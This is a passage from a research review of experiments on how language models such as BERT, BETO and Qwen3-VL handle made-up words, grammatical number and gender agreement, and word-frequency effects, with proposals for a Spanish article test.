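No published study appears to have hidden a Spanish or French article before made-up nouns. The closest is an English experiment by Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*. They compared pairs of sentences that differ only in *this* and *these*, such as "the senators use this ___" and "the senators use these ___", where the same made-up noun fills both blanks. A program generated three sets of 200 pronounceable nouns, and the plurals had an ordinary ending.

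They trained a small relative of BERT on about 16 million words of Wikipedia. The model scored the correct sentence higher in 89% to 91% of pairs. Adding 25 training sentences for each noun didn't raise accuracy, which suggests that the noun's form already gave the model most of the information it needed.

A control supports this explanation. When Oba and colleagues replaced the nouns with invented tokens that had no spelling or ending, accuracy was 47%, about chance. Adding the plural ending to these tokens raised accuracy to 80.5%. The ending therefore provided most of the evidence, and the familiar word pieces in the pronounceable nouns may account for the rest.

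Unlike the article test, the experiment scores each sentence by its pseudo-log-likelihood, so the result depends on how well the determiner predicts the noun as well as on how well the noun predicts the determiner. It also tests English rather than Spanish. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) examines the article before an invented token, but the choice between *a* and *an* depends on sound, not number.

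A Spanish version would need some care with the nouns. Made-up nouns in *-o*, such as *damino*, are safer than those in *-a*, because *daminos* can't be mistaken for a verb in the way that *comanas* can. For a noun such as *zoche*, the ending doesn't show the gender, so the experimenter can't choose between *el/los* and *la/las*. Adding the probabilities of both genders solves this:

log-odds = ln {[P(los) + P(las)] / [P(el) + P(la)]}

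The experimenter would also have to check that the words are new. *Damino* and *zoche* come from a study's list of nouns made by changing the first consonant of real ones, but the list also includes *danta*, a Spanish name for the tapir.

### Recognising a plural and producing one

*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) repeated Berko's original task with language models. The models had to give the plural of 30 made-up nouns in each of four languages. In Spanish, four chat models (ChatGPT-4, DeepSeek, Grok 3 and Mistral) answered every item correctly, while 40 native speakers averaged about 96%. BERT got almost nothing right in any language. For example, it answered *árbol* ("tree") for *zoche* and *hombre* ("man") for *damino*.

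BERT's failure is weak evidence that it cannot recognise a plural. If the researchers gave it a single mask, as its one-word answers suggest, it could not have produced *zoches*, which is very unlikely to be a single token. The prompt also contained an instruction and a worked example, which BERT, unlike chat models, does not learn to follow. Haley's method avoids both problems because it supplies the plural and the model only has to predict a common verb.

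Producing a form also shows more about what a learner has generalised than an agreement test does. An agreement test has two possible answers, and a model that has learned any reliable sign of the plural will get most items right. A learner who has to build a form can do so in several ways, and the choice can show which pattern the learner has extended. Spanish verbs can reveal more about this than Spanish plurals, which are too regular to show much.

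Some Spanish verbs have a second stem that appears in an odd set of forms. *Poner* ("to put") has *pongo* ("I put") and subjunctives such as *ponga* and *pongas*, but *pones* ("you put") and *pone* ("he or she puts"). In 2015, Nevins and colleagues tested whether 107 Spanish speakers would extend this pattern to made-up verbs. A participant might read *llutes* ("you llut") and *lluso* ("I llut") and have to supply the subjunctive. The *poner* pattern gives *llusas*, with the stem of *lluso*, while the alternative is *llutas*. Speakers used the second stem in only 33% of answers.

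Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026), in *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn*, gave the same verbs to transformers, which used the irregular stem in 43% to 49% of cases. Speakers preferred the regular alternative for every verb, whereas the models showed no clear preference or leaned towards the irregular form, depending on how many irregular verbs they were trained on. The models also used the irregular stem more often when a made-up verb resembled a real irregular one, in two of the three training conditions. The researchers found no such effect in speakers, but they had far fewer human answers.

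The type of task may explain part of the difference. When Italian speakers in another experiment chose between two given forms, about 60% preferred the irregular one. Italian speakers may use the pattern more readily, but Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues point out that choosing a form is much easier than producing one. They add that their models always returned the most probable form, which makes the models' task more like choosing. Agreement tests also involve choosing a form, so a high score doesn't imply that the model could produce the right one.

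A second study, *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026), compared five transformers on the same verbs. The models received grammatical labels, such as "subjunctive", along with the letters of each form. Two treated the labels as part of the letter sequence, and three ignored the labels' order. The table shows how often each group used the irregular stem after training on a mix of verbs close to that of real Spanish.

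| | "I" form, as in *pongo* | Subjunctive, as in *pongas* |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 37% | 27–29% |
| Two models with ordered labels | 47–50% | 47–50% |
| Three models with unordered labels | 0–4% | 79–88% |

The three models with unordered labels had done best on real verbs, yet they differed most from the speakers on made-up ones. They extended the irregular stem to the subjunctive but hardly ever to the "I" form, which speakers favoured. Their averages across all forms were 43% to 44%, close to the other two models' 48% to 49%, so the averages alone would have hidden the difference. The made-up verbs also used consonant changes that don't occur in Spanish, so some of the models' errors may come from the unfamiliar sounds rather than the pattern itself.

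The transformers in both verb studies learned from sets of inflected forms labeled for person, number and mood. BETO learned by filling in masked words in ordinary text, without such labels, and its tokenizer often hides the letters that the verb models could use. The results therefore don't predict how BETO would treat a made-up noun, but they show that a model can extend a pattern to new words more often than people do, and to different forms than people choose.

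## New words that have no spelling

The plural *biks* is new to a model, but it still ends in *-s*, and that ending alone may be enough for the model to treat it as plural. Researchers can remove this cue by adding a single new token to the model's vocabulary, with its own vector and no letters. The model then has to learn how the word behaves from the few sentences or pictures that come with it.

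### Training a single vector

The experimenter fills the new entry's vector with random numbers and freezes every other parameter of the model. In a short training phase, the experimenter hides the new word in a few sentences and adjusts its vector to make the word more probable in the gap. The test then uses the word in sentences of a different kind.

The arithmetic shows why a few sentences can be enough. From the words around a gap, the model computes a vector *h*. The score of each vocabulary entry *w* is the product of *h* and the entry's own vector *e*, plus a constant:

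z_w = h · e_w + b_w

When the new word is the right answer, a training step in its simplest form changes the word's vector by

Δe = η · (1 − P(new word)) · h

where η sets the size of the step. The new vector moves in the direction of *h*. Words that fit the gap already have vectors that give a high product with *h*, so the new vector becomes more like theirs. In "I saw the ___ run", most of those words are nouns.

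BERT also uses this vector when the token is visible in the input, so the new word can influence predictions about its neighbours. An agreement test depends on that influence, because the noun is visible and the verb or article is hidden.

Since nothing else in the model changes, success in a new kind of sentence must depend on distinctions the model had already learned. Suppose it learns a new word from "The ___ are asleep" and then prefers *these* to *this* before that word. It must already have had a category that connects the two contexts, and assigned the new word to it. This result is not evidence that the model has learned anything about the suffix *-s*, and the same model might fail on *biks*.

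### Word classes in BERT

In *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*, Kim and Smolensky (2021) used this method to test whether BERT can infer the class of a new word, such as noun or verb. BERT's vocabulary has 1,000 unused entries, whose random vectors never change during ordinary training. For each pair of classes, Kim and Smolensky took two of these entries and trained each on a single sentence. For nouns and verbs, the sentences were "A w1 needs two people" and "She w2 at the group", which have the same length and the new word in the same position.

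The researchers then hid a word in other sentences and compared the probabilities of the two new words. The new noun should be more probable in "Keep everyone else company by sitting in the ___", and the new verb in "The colonel ___ us to a hotel". Each pair of classes had 400 such sentences. Training lasted up to 70 passes over the two training sentences. The researchers used half of the 400 sentences to choose the best point in training and the other half to measure accuracy.

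| Classes compared | Overall accuracy | Sentences that need the first class | Sentences that need the second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun, verb | 88.1% | 87.2% | 89.0% |
| Noun, adjective | 83.1% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Noun, adverb | 67.3% | 63.0% | 71.6% |
| Verb, adjective | 87.3% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Verb, adverb | 78.7% | 80.2% | 77.2% |
| Adjective, adverb | 71.2% | 60.6% | 81.8% |

All six overall scores were significantly above chance (50%). The last two columns show whether BERT had a general preference for one of the two new words. For example, it favoured the new adverb over the new adjective.

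BERT learned slowly, whereas a person who hears "I saw a blick" recognises a noun at once. On average, the best version of BERT came after 51 passes, with a learning rate of 5, thousands of times higher than in later studies of this kind. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, reused the same sentences but put the training sentence into the model's input as an example instead of training a vector. Models that they had trained to learn words this way did better than chance on many of the pairs.

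Kim and Smolensky warn that success on their test is necessary but not sufficient for abstraction. The new vector might end up close to that of a single known noun, in which case BERT would be copying that word's behaviour without using a general category. They suggest looking for a whole region of vectors that work equally well.

*Abstraction via exemplars?* (Misra and Kim, 2023) found such regions by reducing BERT's vectors to two dimensions and marking the positions of 500 known words from each class. During training, the new vectors moved towards the known words of their own class. Misra and Kim then gave new words vectors without training, by picking random points from each region and converting them back into full vectors. Accuracy on Kim and Smolensky's test ranged from 70% to 93%. It was 93% for adjectives and adverbs and 89% for nouns and adverbs, the two pairs on which the trained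 vectors had done worst. BERT's categories were apparently clear enough for these pairs, and the difficulty was in moving a random vector to the right region by training on one sentence.

### New verbs and the limits of the method

Thrush, Wilcox and Levy (2020), in *Investigating Novel Verb Learning in BERT*, had earlier taught BERT new verbs from one or two sentences, also training only the new weights. English verbs often occur in two related patterns, so someone who hears "I daxed the racket to my friend" can expect "I daxed my friend the racket" as well. They trained each verb on one pattern, with the other content words hidden ("The ___ will dax the ___ to the ___"), and tested whether BERT assigned it a higher probability in the related pattern than in unrelated ones. It did 82% of the time.

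Most of the failures involved verbs that can occur with or without an object. After one sentence without an object, BERT usually still rated the verb as likely to take one, but after one sentence with an object, it seldom rated the verb as likely to occur without one. BERT seems to default to expecting an object. It could also default to singular or plural, so accuracy should be reported separately for singular and plural nouns.

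Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023), in *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, found a clearer limit. They first taught BERT two new nouns, *thax* for a substance and *gorx* for the thing it covers, from 12 sentences such as "I sprayed the thax onto the door". BERT then placed the nouns correctly 89.2% of the time across 78 sentence structures, including "Which thax was the gorx sprayed with?" The new nouns' vectors had become similar to those of real nouns with matching meanings.

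The second experiment used a new verb, *blork*, with one arbitrary set of nouns as its subjects and another as its objects. No existing verb has these preferences, so *blork* did not belong to any group of known words. Training only its vector failed even on the training sentences. Learning the verb required training the whole model, with a penalty for changing its other predictions. BERT then placed the nouns correctly 75.5% of the time in other active sentences with the subject before the object, but only 54.2% of the time when the object came first, as in "Which clock has the boy blorked?" Accuracy on passives was 54% to 56%. BERT had mostly learned a word order and had not connected the active and passive uses of the verb.

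Number should be one of the easier cases for this method, because thousands of known nouns already belong to the singular and plural categories. Given the outcome for *blork*, though, a failure would be hard to interpret, because either the model might lack the category or one trainable vector might be too little to express what the word requires.

### Learning gender from *le* and *la*

The experiment closest to the Spanish article test concerns gender in French. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024), in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning*, trained an LSTM and a small transformer on 80 million words of French Wikipedia. They made each new noun by averaging the vectors of two similar nouns of opposite gender, such as *bague* ("ring", feminine) and *bracelet* (masculine). They gave the models one to ten sentences in which only the article showed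 the gender, such as *j'ai vu la ___* ("I saw the ___"). They then tested whether the models chose *verte* or *vert* ("green") after the noun in a sentence without an article.

After one sentence, the LSTM chose the right adjective for 96.5% of masculine nouns and 82.4% of feminine ones. The transformer needed about five sentences to reach 98.0% and 88.6%. In another condition, the models learned the gender from an adjective and had to choose between *lequel* and *laquelle* ("which"). The LSTM scored over 94% for both genders after one sentence. The models could thus apply a noun's gender in one kind of agreement after being trained on the noun only in another.

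The 25 French speakers who did a similar task also scored lower on feminine nouns than on masculine ones. With *lequel* and *laquelle*, their accuracy on feminine nouns was close to chance, so a model can score higher than people on this test.

However, Sukumaran and colleagues allowed training to change the vectors of all words, and the transformer's vector for *le* changed greatly even when the sentences contained only *la*. Some of the transformer's success may therefore come from changes to other words' vectors. Freezing everything except the new noun's vector would rule this out. Both networks also predict the next word, unlike BETO, and have vocabularies of whole words.

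### Learning number from pictures

Even when a new noun has no spelling, the sentences that teach it to a model usually reveal its number. If the training sentence is "The ___ are asleep" and the test is a choice between *jump* and *jumps*, the noun has already appeared with a plural verb. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, avoided this by putting the evidence of number in pictures. They used versions of Qwen3-VL with about 2 billion and 4 billion parameters, which accept both images and text. Qwen3-VL predicts the next word rather than masked words, so the results may not hold for masked language models such as BERT and BETO.

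Each run added two new nouns, which Studdiford and Misra write as [wug] and [wugs]. The starting vectors were random, but with the average and spread of 28 common singular nouns and their plurals, so they resembled nouns without leaning towards either number. The researchers then trained only these two vectors, in one of two ways:

- **Pictures:** An image showed one imaginary creature for [wug] and several for [wugs]. The captions were identical apart from the new noun, as in "Look at the [wug]" and "Look at the [wugs]".
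- **Text:** There was no image, and other words showed the number, as in "The [wug] shook its tail before running away" and "The [wugs] shook their tails before running away".

The researchers used 15 training items for each noun and repeated the training from 50 random starting points. For text, they decided when to stop training by using 280 pairs of sentences that tested agreement. For pictures, they decided by checking whether the model chose the right noun for new images, so no agreement sentence influenced the result even indirectly.

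The test had 2,800 pairs of sentences, 700 for each number of attractors from zero to three. The sentences in each pair differed only in the verb, as in "The tiny [wugs] jump" and "The tiny [wugs] jumps". Both models scored above chance at every number of attractors, whether they had learned the nouns from pictures or from text. Accuracy fell as the number of attractors rose, and it was clearly lower than for real nouns in the same sentences. With nouns learned from pictures, the smaller model scored 74.4%. Two other sets of images gave 67.4% and 69.5%, so the result doesn't depend on one creature, though the choice of images affects accuracy.

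The important baseline for the error rate of about one in four is 50%, the rate expected from guessing, because nothing in the captions distinguished [wug] from [wugs]. The error rate is high for a task on which models usually do well, but each new noun had only 15 training items, while the model was trained on the real nouns in a vast amount of text.

The model did learn the link between pictures and number from language. Its earlier training included images with text, in which a picture of several dogs often came with the word *dogs*. In ordinary text, *dogs* occurs with *are* and *bark*, and Hobbs and McCoy argued in 2026 that such pairings help models acquire the general rule. The experiment shows that the model can use a picture to choose the right verb for a noun that has never occurred in text with that verb or any other sign of number.

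### Where the new vectors went

To find out how the vectors had changed, Studdiford and Misra took 500 singular nouns and their plurals and calculated the average vector of each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction from plural to singular. They measured how far each new noun moved along it during training:

movement = (e_final − e_initial) · (v_sg − v_pl) / ‖v_sg − v_pl‖

A positive value means that the noun moved towards the singular. The table gives the averages for the smaller model.

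| Training | [wug] | [wugs] |
|---|---|---|
| Text | +0.088 | −0.051 |
| Pictures | +0.164 | −0.118 |

All four movements went in the right direction and were significantly different from zero. The nouns moved about twice as far with pictures as with text, but the two kinds of training stopped at different points, so this doesn't mean that training with pictures worked better for number. The movement agrees with Misra and Kim's finding on word classes in BERT, that new words joined regions that known words already occupied.

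### Changing the verb from inside

A vector in the plural region could still affect the verb through a different mechanism than ordinary plurals do. Studdiford and Misra tested this with four interventions on the model's internal vectors, most of them at the last word before the verb. They set up each intervention using only real nouns, before adding the new ones, and then applied it to sentences with [wug] and [wugs].

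Distributed alignment search finds one direction along which swapping the values between a singular and a plural sentence also swaps the predicted verbs. Attribution patching estimates which individual units matter most for the verb and copies their values from one sentence to the other. The other two methods add a fixed vector that pushes the model towards the singular or the plural. One calculates this vector as the difference between the average representations of singular and plural sentences, and the other takes it from a classifier trained to tell them apart.

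The score measures how far an intervention shifts the log-odds towards the other verb form, with zero meaning no effect. If the model gives *is* a probability of 0.4 and *are* 0.1, and the intervention swaps these values, the score is ln(4 × 4), or 2.77.

The new nouns generally scored above zero with all four methods, as real nouns did. A regression on the three methods that work layer by layer found no significant difference between nouns learned from pictures and from text (−0.07, p = .65). The standard error was 0.149, so the data are compatible with a disadvantage of up to about 0.36 for pictures. Each additional attractor lowered the score by 0.88, a much larger effect.

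Distributed alignment search and attribution patching are the better tests because they exchange values between two sentences, which works only if those values differ between [wug] and [wugs]. Adding a fixed plural vector just before the verb would probably make *are* more likely even if the model did not represent whether the subject was singular or plural. Both of the better tests also showed differences between nouns learned from pictures and nouns learned from text. Their scores differed visibly in distributed alignment search when there was no attractor. In a repetition with four more pairs of new words, nouns learned from pictures scored lower in attribution patching when there was at least one attractor. The model does seem to use its existing mechanism for number with the new nouns, but it is less certain that it treats both kinds in the same way.

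### What spelling and context each contribute

A model has never seen a made-up noun such as *biks*, but it can still use the spelling as evidence of the noun's number. A new vocabulary entry has no spelling, so the model's only evidence is the context in which it learns the word.

| | Made-up noun with a spelling | New entry without a spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of number | the ending and other familiar pieces | training sentences or pictures |
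| Training on the new word | none | a few items, changing only its vector |
| What the model must connect | a word's form with its number | one context with another |

A model could pass either test and fail the other. If it had learned only that a final ##s goes with plural words, it would succeed with *biks* but might not predict *these* for a new entry it had seen with *are*. A model that stored every plural as a separate item could still group words into singular and plural, so it would succeed with the new entry but fail on *biks*. Oba and colleagues' model needed only a plural ending to do well with invented tokens, which provides a starting point for the comparison.

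An experimenter could combine the two controls in BETO. They would first train a new entry as a feminine singular noun, using sentences without an article, such as *¡Qué ___ tan bonita!* ("What a pretty ___!"). If BETO then gave *la* a higher probability than *las* before the new noun, it would have applied the number learned from the adjective to the article. Next, they would add the familiar token ##s after the new entry, without further training. A switch from *la* to *las* would have to come from the ending, because the stem has no letters and BETO was trained on it only in the singular.

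## How word frequency affects agreement and how it is controlled

Training a model to restore missing words encourages it to favour common words, since they are more often the right answer. This can distort an agreement test. The model can choose the grammatical form without using grammar if that form is more common, and it may choose the ungrammatical form, even if it has learned agreement, when that form is more common.

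### Four kinds of frequency

"Frequency" can mean four different counts in an agreement test. The table shows them for an English verb and for a Spanish article.

| Frequency of | "The section ___ nothing" (*adds* or *add*) | "___ mujeres" (*las* or *la*) |
|---|---|---|
| the cue | *section* | *mujeres* |
| the target | *adds* | *las* |
| the target relative to its competitor | *adds* compared with *add* | *las* compared with *la* |
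| the pair | *section* together with *adds* | *las* together with *mujeres* |

Each count could affect the result for a different reason. If *section* or *adds* is rare in the training data, the model may not have learned that the word is singular. If *add* is much more common than *adds*, the model may assign it a higher probability whatever the subject is. And if *section* and *adds* often occur together, the model may simply have memorised the combination. These counts tend to rise and fall together in ordinary text, so a test needs a way to separate them.

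### Sorting, regression and retraining

The simplest control is to sort the test items by frequency and compare the error rates. This shows whether errors correlate with rarity, but not whether rarity causes them, because rare words differ from common ones in other ways. For example, tokenizers split rare words into more pieces, and rare words often have specialised meanings.

An experimenter can also balance the test items by frequency in advance. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, compared models trained on speech to children with models trained on Wikipedia. They sorted nouns and verbs into ten bands by their counts in each training text and chose test words from every band. Their sentence pairs change the noun and keep the verb, as in "the resident awaits" and "the residents awaits". Scoring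 only the verb compares the same word in two contexts, so the verb's frequency favours neither sentence.

A regression estimates the effect of one frequency while holding others constant, as Arnett and colleagues did for Spanish nouns. It adjusts only for what the researcher has measured, and its estimates become uncertain when two counts nearly always rise together.

Retraining gives the strongest evidence. The researcher removes sentences containing certain words from the training text, puts back a chosen number of them, and trains a new model. Almost everything else stays the same, so a change in the error rate can be attributed to the change in frequency. The drawback is that the researcher has to train a new model for every frequency.

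Researchers can also check for effects of pair frequency with less computation by using the same training text to build a simple model that only counts word sequences. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) uses a model of three-word sequences to test how much the rarity of strings such as "was lasted by" explains which English passives people reject.

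### Three hypotheses about BERT

In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) used both sorting and retraining to study subject-verb agreement in BERT. They needed exact word counts, but part of the original BERT's training text is no longer public, so they trained their own version on 2.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They compared three hypotheses with different predictions.

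| Hypothesis | Subject and verb never seen together | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal rule-follower | no extra errors | no extra errors |
| Item memoriser, which stores word combinations | performs poorly | more errors |
| Rule-follower with noisy knowledge of words | few extra errors | more errors, caused by mistaking the number of the subject or verb |

Under the last hypothesis, the model has the right rule but sometimes applies it to wrong information. For example, a model that misclassified *run* as a singular verb would produce "the dog run" while following the rule correctly.

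Wei and colleagues tested BERT on 23,298 of Linzen's Wikipedia sentences and on about 7.5 million nonsense sentences. They built the nonsense sentences, such as "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect", by putting 200 nouns and 336 verbs into 56 frames taken from real sentences. They kept only frames in which only the subject shows whether the verb should be singular or plural.

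They then separated subject-verb pairs that had occurred in the same training sentence from pairs that never had. For comparison, they calculated how often two simple lookup strategies would fail. One always chooses the more common verb form, and the other chooses the form that occurred more often with the subject.

| Error rate | Natural, seen | Natural, unseen | Nonsense, seen | Nonsense, unseen |
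|---|---|---|---|---|
| More common verb form | 39.1% | 39.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Form more common with this subject | 22.9% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% |
| BERT | 3.3% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 17.6% |

BERT's error rate on unseen pairs was far below the 50% expected of a lookup table, which rules out the item memoriser. But BERT isn't an ideal rule-follower either, because it made more errors on unseen pairs than on seen ones, by 5.5 percentage points in natural sentences and 2 in nonsense ones. Words that have never occurred together are often rare, though, and their rarity alone could cause the extra errors, even if the new pairing has no effect.

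### *Combat* and *combats*

Wei and colleagues found the largest differences in error rate when they compared the frequencies of the two verb forms. In nonsense sentences, BERT's error rate was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the incorrect one, and 62.5% when the incorrect form was at least 16 times as common.

For example, *combat* occurred 102 times as often as *combats* in the training text, partly because *combat* is also a noun. BERT was wrong 79.6% of the time when the answer was *combats*, but only 0.2% of the time when it was *combat*. The most extreme case was *long*, which is usually an adjective and occurred 490 times as often as *longs*. BERT was wrong 98.5% of the time when the answer was *longs*, but never when it was *long*.

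A competitor 16 times as common has an advantage of ln 16, or about 2.8, in log-odds, which the evidence from the subject must outweigh. In a nonsense sentence, it often didn't. Frequency wasn't the only factor, however, since a model that always chose the more common form would have been wrong on 100% of these items instead of 62.5%.

These comparisons still can't show whether a verb form's absolute frequency matters or its frequency relative to its competitor, because a form that is high in one is usually high in the other. For example, *combats* might be hard because it is rare or because *combat* is so common.

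### Retraining with 60 verbs

To separate the two explanations, Wei and colleagues chose 60 verbs, such as *announce* and *prefer*, and removed every sentence containing them from the training text. They then put sentences back so that each singular and plural form occurred exactly *n* times, and trained a new BERT for each of nine values of *n* from 1 to 10,000. The training sets differed in size by less than 1%, and the models were almost equally good at restoring masked words in general.

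The error rate fell steadily as *n* rose. The table gives error rates on nonsense sentences for some of the models.

| Occurrences of each form | Pair seen in training | Pair never seen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.7% | 45.1% |
| 30 | 29.6% | 30.8% |
| 100 | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| 1,000 | 20.4% | 20.0% |
| 10,000 | 15.4% | 14.5% |

Since both forms of each verb were equally common, the absolute frequency of the target must have caused the improvement. The table also helps explain the earlier gap between seen and unseen pairs. When all the verbs had the same frequency, having seen a particular subject and verb together lowered the error rate by at most three percentage points, and at 300 or more occurrences the difference was less than one point.

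Wei and colleagues used a second set of models to test the effect of relative frequency. They held one form of each verb at 100 or 1,000 occurrences and varied the other between 1 and 10,000. They varied the singular for 30 of the verbs and the plural for the other 30, so that neither the singular nor the plural was always rarer. The models made more errors on the target form when the competing form was more common, although the target occurred as often as before. An imbalance between two forms therefore causes errors even when the model has had plenty of examples of both.

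### Tracing the errors

The remaining hypothesis is that BERT follows the agreement rule but has noisy knowledge of words. If so, word frequency can affect agreement, but all errors should come from mistaking the number of the subject or the verb. To test this, Wei and colleagues trained two classifiers, small networks that predict grammatical number from BERT's internal vectors. The subject classifier received the vector at the masked position and predicted whether the sentence needed a singular or plural verb. The verb classifier received the vector of a visible verb, with the subject hidden, and predicted whether the verb was singular or plural.

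The results for absolute frequency fitted the hypothesis. The subject classifier did equally well however rare the verbs were, while the verb classifier made more errors on rarer verbs. The two classifiers' combined errors came close to BERT's error rate on agreement. BERT apparently identified the subject's number just as well when the verb was rare, but hadn't learned which form of the verb was singular.

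Raising the relative frequency of the competing form greatly increased BERT's agreement errors but had no clear effect on the verb classifier. BERT's vectors contained the number of both the subject and the verb, yet BERT still chose the more common form. Wei and colleagues couldn't tell whether the preference for common words overrides the rule in these cases or whether BERT has no rule that covers them. *Evaluating Syntactic Abilities of Language Models*, Wei and Garrette's (2021) summary for general readers, describes agreement in BERT as competing with word frequency rather than as a rule that BERT must follow.

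### How many examples a verb form needs

Wei and colleagues estimate that BERT needs 10 to 100 examples to learn a verb form's number. In principle, one example could be enough, because anyone who reads "All of the dogs dax" can tell that *dax* is a plural form.

The estimate of 10 to 100 examples seems to conflict with Haley's finding that BERT got 87% of verbs right after made-up nouns. Tokenization may explain the difference. The estimate comes from 60 verbs whose singular and plural forms each had to be a single token to fit the mask, so the model couldn't use the *-s* of *announces* and had to learn the number of each form from its contexts. The made-up plural *biks*, in contrast, is split into familiar tokens. The estimate therefore applies to words whose ending is not a separate token. In BETO, these include single-token plurals such as *mujeres*, but not *naranjas*, which is split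 into *naranja* + *##s*.

### Noun frequency makes little difference

A year before Wei's study, Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*. They tested BERT, GPT-2 and Transformer-XL on 700 to 900 nouns each, using ten tests of agreement with verbs and with *himself* or *themselves*. For each noun and test, they generated 500 sentences, choosing the other words at random, and measured how strongly the model preferred the grammatical versions.

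Noun frequency explained no more than 0.1% of the variation in these scores, although the nouns occurred anywhere from about a hundred to a million times. Still, nouns that scored high on one test tended to score high on others, and 24 of 30 comparisons between models showed significant positive correlations. Yu and colleagues conclude that some property of how people use these nouns must make their number easier or harder to learn, but they could not identify it.

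The variation is puzzling because nouns seem easy to learn. Yu and colleagues added new nouns to the vocabularies of BERT and GPT-2 and trained the models on five sentences such as "The wug is ___", with an adjective in the gap. The models then scored roughly the same on the new nouns as on real ones. Sentences in which only the meaning suggested a plural, such as "The wuz nodded in unison", helped with *themselves* but hardly with verbs.

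### Does the difference between cue and target explain the conflict?

Yu and colleagues varied the cue, whereas Wei and colleagues varied the target. Yu's scoring method also largely removes the effect of the target's frequency. For "The horse walks", the score is

½ {[log P(walks | horse) − log P(walk | horse)] + [log P(walk | horses) − log P(walks | horses)]}

As in paired scoring of articles, a general preference for *walk* over *walks* cancels out, so a noun could get a good score even if the model gave *walk* the higher probability after both *horse* and *horses*. Each noun also appeared with hundreds of random verbs, so differences between verbs averaged out.

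The best evidence for this explanation comes from Wei and colleagues, who plotted the error rate for each of their 200 nouns against the noun's frequency. BERT did no better on common nouns than on rare ones, so on the same sentences it was sensitive to the frequency of the verb but not of the noun. This makes sense, because the model only has to recognize whether the noun is singular or plural, whereas it has to choose between two verb forms to fill the gap.

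However, Wei's nouns all occurred at least 100 times, and Yu's least frequent nouns occurred about as often. If a model needs 10 to 100 examples to learn a noun's number, as it does for verbs, it had already learned the number of nearly all these nouns. That can't be the whole explanation, since errors on verbs kept falling between 100 and 10,000 occurrences. Still, neither study shows what happens with very rare nouns.

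Two newer tests use rarer words. For *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) rebuilt the BLiMP sentence pairs with nouns, verbs and adjectives from three frequency bands. They tested seven models that predict the next word, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families.

| Accuracy | Common words | Rare words | Very rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 92.5% | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| Subject and verb | 83.4% | 87.2% | 85.8% |
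| One type of passive sentence | 80.4% | 74.9% | 65.8% |

Rare words didn't lower accuracy on agreement, but accuracy on the passive sentences fell by almost 15 percentage points. A model has to learn separately for each verb whether it allows a passive, whereas a noun's form usually shows its number. White and Arase suggest that rare words can even make agreement easier by removing misleading word combinations. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has", the familiar sequence *sergeants have* makes the model more likely to choose *have*. Replacing *sergeants* with *zombis* makes the wrong continuation less familiar.

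The words in the last band are less rare for these models than they seem. Each occurs 16 to 160 times per billion words in ordinary English, so it would appear at least 16,000 times in a trillion words of similar training text. White and Arase had no word counts from the actual training texts.

Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025), in *LongTail-Swap*, had exact word counts because they tested models trained on a known text of 10 million or 100 million words. They sorted nouns and verbs by how often they occurred in that text, from more than 512 times down to never, and excluded rare forms of common words. Their agreement items come in sets of four, such as "This renunciation", "These renunciations", "This renunciations" and "These renunciation". Every word appears in one correct and one incorrect phrase, which limits how much a common word can favor either the correct or the incorrect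 phrases.

Accuracy on agreement was 12.6 percentage points lower for the rarest words than for the most common in models trained on 10 million words, and 7.9 points lower in those trained on 100 million. On items that tested word meaning, the drops were 31.9 and 29.1 points. The frequency of the cue therefore affects agreement when a noun is rare enough, but much less than it affects accuracy on meaning. Algayres and colleagues suggest that a separate token for the plural *-s* may let a model detect an agreement error without knowing the noun.

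The distinction between cue and target therefore explains most of the conflict, as long as the noun appeared often enough in the model's training data. BETO is a partial exception, since it distinguished singular from plural better for frequent nouns. This may be because the article test doesn't separate a noun's frequency from how often it occurs with its correct article. Yu's sentences paired nouns with random verbs, so even a common noun might never have occurred with its verb in training. But the article test's only candidates are articles, which nearly every noun occurs with, so a noun that is ten times as common will also have occurred about ten times as often with its correct article.

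### What this means for articles

The absolute frequency of the target can be ignored in an article test because the target is always a very common word. Even the rarest of the eight articles appears far more than 10,000 times in the three billion words of Spanish used to train BETO, which is ample data for learning which articles are singular.

Although *la* and *las* are both very common, one may be more common than the other, and this imbalance could affect which one a model prefers. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, show how such an imbalance can affect the choice between *is* and *are*, which are also very common. They tested English next-word models of up to 410 million parameters at many points during training. Early on, the models almost always preferred *is*, whatever the subject. For verbs such as *admire*, they preferred the plural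 form, which is more common in the training text. The models then began to match the verb to the word just before it, and finally improved on all types of sentence, including those with attractors.

BETO is well past the comparable stage in Spanish, when a model might choose *la* before every feminine noun. It chose the wrong article for only 2% to 3% of plural nouns with their original tokens. Half of the scores behind that figure came from indefinite articles, where the imbalance between singular and plural is greater. Even if every error had involved an indefinite article, the error rate for indefinite articles would be only 4% to 6%, far below the 62.5% that Wei and colleagues found for lopsided verbs.

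However, BETO's test used real nouns directly beside the gap, which give strong evidence of number. A made-up noun gives weaker evidence, so the same bias toward the singular could change the model's answer. If accuracy on made-up plurals were much lower with *unas* than with *las*, the frequency of the articles would be a likely cause.

### How co-occurrence can help a rule to form

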